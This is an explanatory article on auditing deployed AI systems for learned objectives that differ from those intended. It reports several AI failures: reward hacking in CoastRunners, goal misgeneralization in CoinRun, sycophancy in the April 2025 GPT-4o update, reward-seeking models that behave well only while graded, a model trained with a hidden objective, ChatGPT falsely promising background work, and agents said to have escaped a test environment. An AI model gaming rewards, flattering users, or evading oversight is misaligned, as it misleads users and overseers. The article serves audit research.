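# Auditing what a deployed AI system has learned to count as success, to ignore, or to treat as normal

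## How a trained system comes to pursue, overlook or accept things nobody chose

An AI audit is a structured examination of whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Some audits look for discrimination, security holes or breaches of the law. Others look for faults that the system picked up in training and that its ordinary performance figures don't show. The system may pursue a score instead of the result the score was meant to measure, overlook cases it should notice, or treat a defect as normal.

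Such faults can arise because nobody writes out the rules of a trained system. Developers start with a model, a mathematical function containing adjustable numbers called weights (large language models have billions of them), and choose a measure of how well the model is doing. A training program then changes the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction improves that measure. The weights end up encoding whatever rules happened to improve it, whether or not the developers intended them.

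An auditor has to distinguish three things. The *intended behaviour* is what the people responsible for a system say it should do, stated in testable terms. The *training target* is the measured quantity that training pushes up or down. It is usually a *proxy*, which stands in for something harder to measure. The *learned objective* is what the system's behaviour tends towards in practice, and auditors infer it from how the system acts when conditions change.

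### What training pushes on

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as scans with and without signs of pneumonia. It learns from examples that already carry the right answer, or *label*. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a *loss*, a number that grows as its answers move away from the labels. A common loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and climbs steeply as *p* falls. It doesn't depend on how the classifier reached its answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

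A recommender chooses what to show each user, typically by predicting what that user will do. Click-through rate is a common measure because a click is often the first step in an interaction, according to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025). Larger platforms predict other actions too. The social network X released the code of its feed ranker in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 user actions whose probability the ranker predicts, from likes, replies and clicks to blocks and reports. The choice of action matters. In the online-shopping experiments of *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025), switching a ranking model's target between clicks, additions to the basket and completed orders took a few lines of code and, with everything else equal, significantly changed the value of goods sold.

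An anomaly detector for industrial machinery or payments usually has no labels to learn from. It learns instead from a *baseline*, past data that its builders take to be normal, and scores each new observation by how far it departs from that baseline. Builders rarely know that the baseline is clean. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that training data often contain undetected anomalies, since nobody knows in advance what the anomalies are. A detector trained on such data will tend to treat later faults as normal if they resemble those anomalies.

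Developers train a language model towards several targets in turn. First the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it further on examples of the outputs its developers want. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs or takes actions, a *grader* gives each a number called the *reward*, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues explain in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from a *reward model* trained to imitate human judgements, not directly from people. The target is therefore a proxy for those judgements, which are themselves a proxy for good answers.

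### Two old experiments: a wrong target and a right one

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one of the best-known examples, in which an agent (a program that takes actions) played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

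An agent can learn something other than the intended behaviour even when its reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 and everything else is worth nothing, so the reward matches the intended behaviour exactly. In every training level, the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

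*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a rerun of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way, so the agent's score alone is weak evidence that it had learned to seek the coin. The researchers think the 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they watched, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

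"Run to the right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the agent's behaviour as descriptions of what it learned. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. They also tested the suspected cause and found that when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

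The two cases need different checks and repairs. In the boat race, the reward stayed high while the result was bad, so comparing points with finishing positions would have exposed the fault, and the repair is to change the target. In CoinRun, the reward fell only after somebody moved the coin, and the repair was more varied training data.

### Why the same data fit several objectives, and why nobody notices

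In the CoinRun training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned identical rewards, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that, more generally, training can end at either of two settings of the weights that both perform well on the training data but differ on the data the system meets later. The outcome depends on the model's *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of rule that its design makes easy to learn, and on chance, including the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect the system to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or brings reward more often along the way.

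A system can learn an unintended goal even when that goal and the intended one do not coincide perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but protected it from a monster. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. In test games of 200 steps, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Training had rewarded apples and never shields, so it contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, did not do this.

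Language models show the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten worked arithmetic examples. Each had exactly two unknown quantities, and the computer asked for their values before giving the answer. When given 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?", even though the prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values.

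This also happens outside toy problems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data, the examples developers keep back from training to check the result. The paper found that such models behaved very differently in use, and it gives examples from medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

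When a system learns something nobody chose, the usual checks often miss it. The software raises no error, because it is computing exactly what its weights specify. Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same coincidental patterns, so the test score stays high. A recommender's dashboard may well show the click rate, which is also its training target. The problem is even harder to detect if a language model has become *reward-seeking*, meaning that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model and a well-behaved one can look identical while a grader is watching.

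### In what sense a system "has" an objective

Researchers use the word "objective" in two ways. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) separates a *behavioural objective*, which a system's behaviour appears to optimise, from a *mesa-objective*, which the system uses in its decision process. The first term applies very broadly, arguably even to a bottle cap, whose behavioural objective would be to behave like a bottle cap.

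Marks and colleagues also define objectives by behaviour, but their test is stricter. On their definition, a language model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from training. They do not require the model to represent the goal internally. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies a similar idea by measuring how well the assumption that a system is maximising some quantity predicts what it does. The paper acknowledges that a system that reliably achieves the worst possible result can score as high as one that reliably achieves the best, since neither is likely to be an accident.

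Other researchers want to look inside the system, because behaviour alone can mislead. A system that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model steer through a grid to a marked square. They recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's from its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it works, and its moves broadly agreed with that map. In the behavioural tests, when the grid contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key.

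Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach measures anything objective. A mouse crossing a maze may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its path fits all three goals. To test the approach of looking inside a system, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. They did no better than guessing. The mouse example remains a sound objection to inferring goals from behaviour, but the network result is weaker evidence against Arghal and colleagues than it may seem, because reading a known goal from one model's activations is much easier than recognising unknown goals across many sets of weights.

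An audit needs a description that predicts what the system will do in new conditions, such as "The agent runs right, so it will miss a coin that is out of its way." That description makes the same prediction whatever the weights represent, so the audit can leave the philosophical question open.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer can only partly predict a system's behaviour in new conditions from its past behaviour, even if the system is competent and always chooses the best action according to its own beliefs. Their example is a medical AI choosing between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI has learned the true effects of both treatments on ordinary patients, but now meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two different internal models of the disease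 fit everything observers have seen so far, yet they recommend opposite treatments for these patients. Under some conditions the theorem lets an observer rule out at least one action in advance, but here it rules out neither treatment. Watching the system treat more ordinary patients would not help, so the auditor has to create the new condition and test the system in it, or find evidence other than behaviour.

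### What an auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can do depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds: black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information), white-box (the full model) and "outside-the-box" (information about how developers built and deployed the system). For a system already in use, it helps to separate outside-the-box access to usage logs from access to training records, because auditors can use them to answer different questions.

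| Access | What the auditor can examine | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Responses to inputs of the auditor's own choosing | Does the result change when one feature of the input changes? Does the system fail on a case the auditor has thought of? |
| Usage logs | Real requests, the system's outputs and what users did next | What do people use it for? How often does a suspected fault occur, and whom does it affect? |
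| Training data and reward signals | Examples, labels, baselines and graders' scores | What did training push up? Which coincidences did the data contain? Where might a habit have come from? |
| Weights | Activations, and the effects of training the model further | Do the activations carry information that the outputs leave out? Does further training bring out a dormant behaviour? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least have access to outputs, because they give direct evidence about the system itself. Casper and colleagues agree that this access is useful but think it is far from enough. An outsider cannot test every possible input or study the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

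Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of auditors who did not know what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the training data contained explicit statements of the relevant facts, which is rare in real training data.

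Auditors sometimes benefit more from extra queries and computing power than from deeper access to a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits while varying the number of queries, the computing power and the depth of access. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input. Both results come from small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the relative importance of these resources may differ for large commercial systems.

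Outsiders mostly get access only to a system's outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions set in advance. They could not query the main model involved.

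## Comparing what the system should do with what it was trained to maximise

An audit can begin before anyone runs the system. The auditor writes down what the system should do, finds out what it was trained to maximise or minimise, and looks for cases where the two differ. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls this a target audit. One of its examples is a click metric. A short-run rise in clicks doesn't necessarily mean a rise in product value or user welfare, which are different targets and often change over different periods.

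### The procedure

The auditor starts by writing down what the system should do, in statements that data could contradict. For example, "Two patients with the same score are about equally ill, whatever their race" is testable, while "The system helps patients with complex needs" is too vague to test. A good statement specifies the decision the system informs, the people it covers, the outcome that matters and the period over which it matters.

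The second step is to find the exact training target. The auditor needs to know which recorded quantity served as the label, over what period and for which people. If training combined several quantities, the auditor also needs to know the weight on each. The auditor can get these details from the training code, but may not be able to get them from a written description of it.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, health care and employment. In child welfare, the useful prediction is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome for a child with recorded features X if the agency takes no action. The records don't show this directly, because some of the children received investigations and services that changed what happened next. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the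 expected outcome under the agency's past decisions. It can rate a child as low-risk because services worked for similar children, and an agency relying on that score might then withhold the services.

Training only on untreated cases can fix this if the recorded features account for the agency's past choices and some children of every kind went untreated. Without a hint in the prompt, the five newest models wrote suitable code in only 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct it. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, the success rate rose to 99–100%.

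The auditor should also ask who chose the target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

Next, the auditor lists what the proxy leaves out and what it wrongly includes. For a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, the list would include answers that please the user but are wrong. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims but used inaccurate claims as its proxy, which also included honest mistakes. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct their targets, describes their practice of "poking holes" in a label by looking for cases it puts in the wrong category, which they considered necessary but not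 sufficient.

An omission does the most damage when it affects some cases more than others. If every patient's medical bills understated their illness by the same proportion, a ranking by cost would still put the sickest first.

Finally, the auditor takes an outcome that training did not use and compares it across cases with the same score. Write R for the score, H for the outcome, and A and B for two groups of cases. The system passes if

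E[H | R = r, A] = E[H | R = r, B]

at every score r. In practice, the auditor sorts cases into bands by score and compares the average outcome for each group within each band. Fixing the score matters because the system treats those cases alike, so they ought to be alike in whatever the score stands for.

The auditor then repeats the comparison with the training target in place of H. If the groups match on the target but differ on H, the model has learned its target well and the target is the problem. If they differ on both, the model may also be predicting its target badly for one of the groups.

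### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for a commercial algorithm used across the United States. Health systems relied on it to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the country each year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year, without race as an input.

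The sample came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues also used laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score.

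The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap but does not indicate what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to predict.

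The algorithm did well at predicting spending, its target. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that checked predictions only against spending would have found little wrong.

The problem arose because the link between spending and illness differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Since the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white one, a Black patient has to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost, and a more accurate cost model would not have closed that gap.

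To see the effect of changing the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table covers only patients held back from training and describes those each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

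| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model captured more of its own training target than the others did, but the differences in performance were fairly small. The share of Black patients among those selected, however, nearly doubled between the first row and the last.

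The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because this result comes from past records, it shows that the change improved the measure that had exposed the fault, but not whether patients in a live programme did better.

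Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, reached a similar conclusion about the target using AEquity, a metric based on how learnable each group's data are. The metric differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients when high-risk patients were defined by predicted total cost, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when they were defined by predicted chronic conditions.

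*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns the approach into a four-step guide for organisations. According to TechTarget, the guide includes a screening table in which an organisation lists each algorithm with its ideal target, actual target and risk of bias.

### Twitter's feed and what its users said they wanted

Unlike Obermeyer's team, outsiders auditing a social-media feed usually can't see the algorithm's scores, but they can compare the posts it picks with those a simpler rule would have picked.

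Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison for Twitter, now X. Its ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They compared two feeds for the same person at one moment and did not assign users to different feeds.

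The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selection was also angrier (0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 SD). After reading it, users felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side.

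Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so it was succeeding by the company's measure. The audit shows that a system built to predict engagement was barely better than a chronological list at giving people what they said they wanted, and was worse for political content. It doesn't show that users disliked the feed as a whole.

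Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets they had rated highest. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But much of this reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen people's existing views.

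The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to rank, and the algorithm had chosen half of them, so a platform ranking all its available tweets might get a different result. They also caution that their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey, and that data from a single point in time can't show long-term effects. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell without the increase in one-sided content.

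A newer audit of X used a different standard of success, users' personal values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users in autumn 2024 about values such as tradition or caring for others. They then measured which values appeared in the posts available from followed accounts, and which of those posts the algorithm promoted. Users' values correlated positively with the available posts (0.30) but negatively with what the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

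Part of the explanation may be that the training target includes replies. The posts people liked and reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This is a good lead for an auditor, but the evidence is thin. The engagement data covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the proposed mechanism still needs a causal test.

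### Choosing an outcome to compare against

The comparison outcome is also a measurement, and it has its own omissions. A count of chronic conditions, for example, includes only diagnosed ones. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates their illness, and the true gap at equal scores would be larger than the measured one. Laboratory values helped because a blood test doesn't depend on a doctor's impression, although somebody still has to order it. The researchers also had to check that the care programme had not itself improved patients' health enough to distort the comparison. Survey answers may not predict what people do, so economists have often preferred to rely on behaviour.

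*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crime a person has committed, from targets that people could measure but haven't, such as detailed health needs. If the target is measurable, an auditor can ask for it to be properly assessed in a sample of cases. For targets that nobody can observe, the paper recommends checking whether the result holds under different plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to the target.

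Even a good measure of illness may be the wrong target for a care programme, because the sickest patients may not benefit most, although health systems assume they will. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a 2026 study of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, compared choosing patients by predicted risk with choosing them by predicted benefit. Choosing by predicted benefit led to meaningfully fewer acute care visits. It tended to pick people with new diagnoses, insurance denials or social needs, whom extra help could still keep out of hospital, while the risk-based approach favoured people with several established conditions. An auditor who only replaced cost with illness as the target would have missed this difference.

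Sometimes no outcome is good enough to stand for success, but everyone agrees on something the score should not measure. Coston offers a statistical test for this situation. The auditor rescales the score separately for each outcome, so that the predictions are comparable, and then tests whether it predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the forbidden one. Passing is evidence against that fault, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

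In Coston's main example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and undergraduate grades. It passed the test for gender but failed it for race, which was the best-predicted of four outcomes for 91% of students. The 91% figure calls for caution because 93% of the students are recorded as white, and after rescaling, even a useless score gives a low error on an outcome that nearly everyone shares. But a measure that is unaffected by an outcome's frequency also supports the concern. In pairs of one white and one non-white student, the model scored the white student higher about 89% of the time, but in pairs where one student had above-median first-year grades and the other didn't, it scored the better student higher only 63% of the time.

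### When people disagree about what counts as success

People can disagree about what a system is for, even with a perfect measurement. The maker of the health-care algorithm had reasons to predict cost, since the care programmes exist partly to save money and an industry evaluation had judged the ten most widely used algorithms on how accurately they predicted cost. If the algorithm was meant to find the patients who would cost the most, it worked as intended. Obermeyer and colleagues judged it against illness because its stated goal was to predict complex health needs. A patient the programme passed over would presumably agree with them, while an insurer might not. For social media, Epstein and colleagues ask whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, of the average user or of each individual.

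The auditor can leave that decision to others and report the result under each definition. This works best if the auditor lists the definitions, and who holds each one, before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to keep only the results that support a preferred conclusion. The auditor then runs the same comparison on the same cases for every definition, and separates findings that hold under all of them from those that vary with the definition.

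The table of health-care models can be read as showing that total cost is the best training target only for someone who cares about total cost. The model trained on avoidable cost is better for someone who wants to prevent emergencies, and the model trained on chronic conditions is better for someone who wants to reach the sickest patients. The insurer and the patient can both accept those figures and still disagree about which column matters.

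*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) sets out a reporting checklist for medical AI along similar lines. Developers should declare their proxy and repeat the analysis with clinically justified alternatives. If human reviewers supply the comparison outcome, they should see only the records available at the time, and patients who later had the outcome should be mixed with patients who did not. Developers should also keep the reviewers' raw disagreements, because a single averaged label would hide them.

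## Searching live use for behaviour nobody thought to test

A target audit finds only the faults an auditor can describe in advance. To find the others, the auditor has to look at what the system does for real users. The easiest evidence to get is users' reactions, such as ratings and complaints, which most developers already collect. OpenAI gave that evidence too much weight in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days.

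### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finishes training its ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

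Before the launch, the new model generally did well in offline tests on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and decided to launch the model.

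OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

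OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

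### What users approve of, and what they never report

More thumbs-up data would not have exposed this fault. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, and the A/B test then measured how much users liked its answers. Users can rate an answer higher because it is more accurate or because it is more flattering, and the rating doesn't show which. An auditor needs a measure that training did not use, just as Obermeyer's team needed a measure of illness to expose the fault in an algorithm trained on cost.

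Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used a language model to pick out conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Some also showed signs that the harm had already happened. Among these, ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that clashed with their own values, since many said they regretted it. Ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

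Users chose whether to give these ratings, and they rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show how the same people would have rated a better answer. Even so, the pattern suggests that users' approval reflects only the harms they notice. A thumbs-up is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong, though a thumbs-down is still worth investigating.

User complaints can also miss many failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish them. A language model labelled 100,000 of the English chats and marked 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Often the user accepted a confident wrong answer, or got a plausible answer to a different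 question from the one they meant.

The 79% figure overstates how often users miss a failure. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so they couldn't object. In longer conversations the figure fell to 50%. The failure labels are also less certain than the 94% agreement between two language models suggests, because both models worked from the same short report of tags. When they read the conversations themselves, agreement fell to 86%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The newer models failed far less often. Most of their failures again drew no complaint, but the original users never saw those answers.

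Individual users can't see some faults. People who get worse advice than others can't compare it with the advice others got, and they rarely know when an answer has left out a warning. If a chatbot helps somebody write a cruel message, the person it hurts isn't in the conversation.

### Drawing a random sample and a suspicious one

An auditor can instead examine the conversations themselves. The auditor draws two samples, one at random and one chosen by warning signs, has a language model judge each conversation, and groups the problems it finds. People then check the groups, and the auditor measures how common each problem is in successive versions of the system. The random sample shows how often a problem occurs across all use. The sample chosen by warning signs turns up more problems for the same effort, but it can't show how common they are overall.

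A random sample that contains no faults still gives an upper bound on how common they are. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Finding no faults in 30,000 random conversations therefore puts the rate below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The same arithmetic works for a fraud detector's decisions or a recommender's feeds.

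Within that limit, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce nearly 10,000 faulty ones. The limit also holds only if the judge detects every instance. If it detects only 90%, the limit rises to about 1 in 9,000.

An auditor may need to see a new fault several times before recognising it as a pattern. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that their audit of ChatGPT would reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for as many as ten new types. With about 700,000 samples, the lowest rate they could hope to rule out was roughly 0.003%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that 100,000 samples, about a seventh as many, are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that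 rate.

A random sample will usually miss very rare faults. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate to account for this, but this works only if the auditor has some idea which conversations are risky.

### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

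Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, treated a user's worsening mood as a warning sign. The study used OpenAI's internal reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user grew more upset, frustrated or discouraged, and then to assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec.

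In one case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake, and kept insisting that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times while the user waited for hours. Another user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro and lost data when the code deleted entire rows. There were also smaller irritations, such as eight replies in a row that ended with the same offer of help when ChatGPT could have taken the next step.

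The judges sometimes found a problem by luck. In one case, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", ChatGPT had helped a user polish messages begging somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges flagged the conversation because the messages described the user's distress.

A doubled rate is a modest gain. If 2 in 100 ordinary conversations broke a rule, about 4 in 100 of the selected ones would. A worsening mood is also a poor sign of sycophancy, because flattery tends to please people. Disagreement from the user may be a better one. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't.

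Consent limits what such a search can cover. Sheahan used only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. In a later study under the same rule, Williams and colleagues also left out Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. People who opt out may well have the most sensitive questions. Finding no cases of a behaviour in the remaining conversations does not put an upper limit on how often it occurs among the people left out.

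### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 conversations contain a certain fault. A judge that catches 90% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would give these results:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged conversations contain the fault, and reporting the flagged share as the fault rate would overstate the true rate elevenfold. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this, but the correction is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the judge actually flags 0.9% of sound conversations and the auditor believes the figure is 1%, the corrected estimate is slightly below zero.

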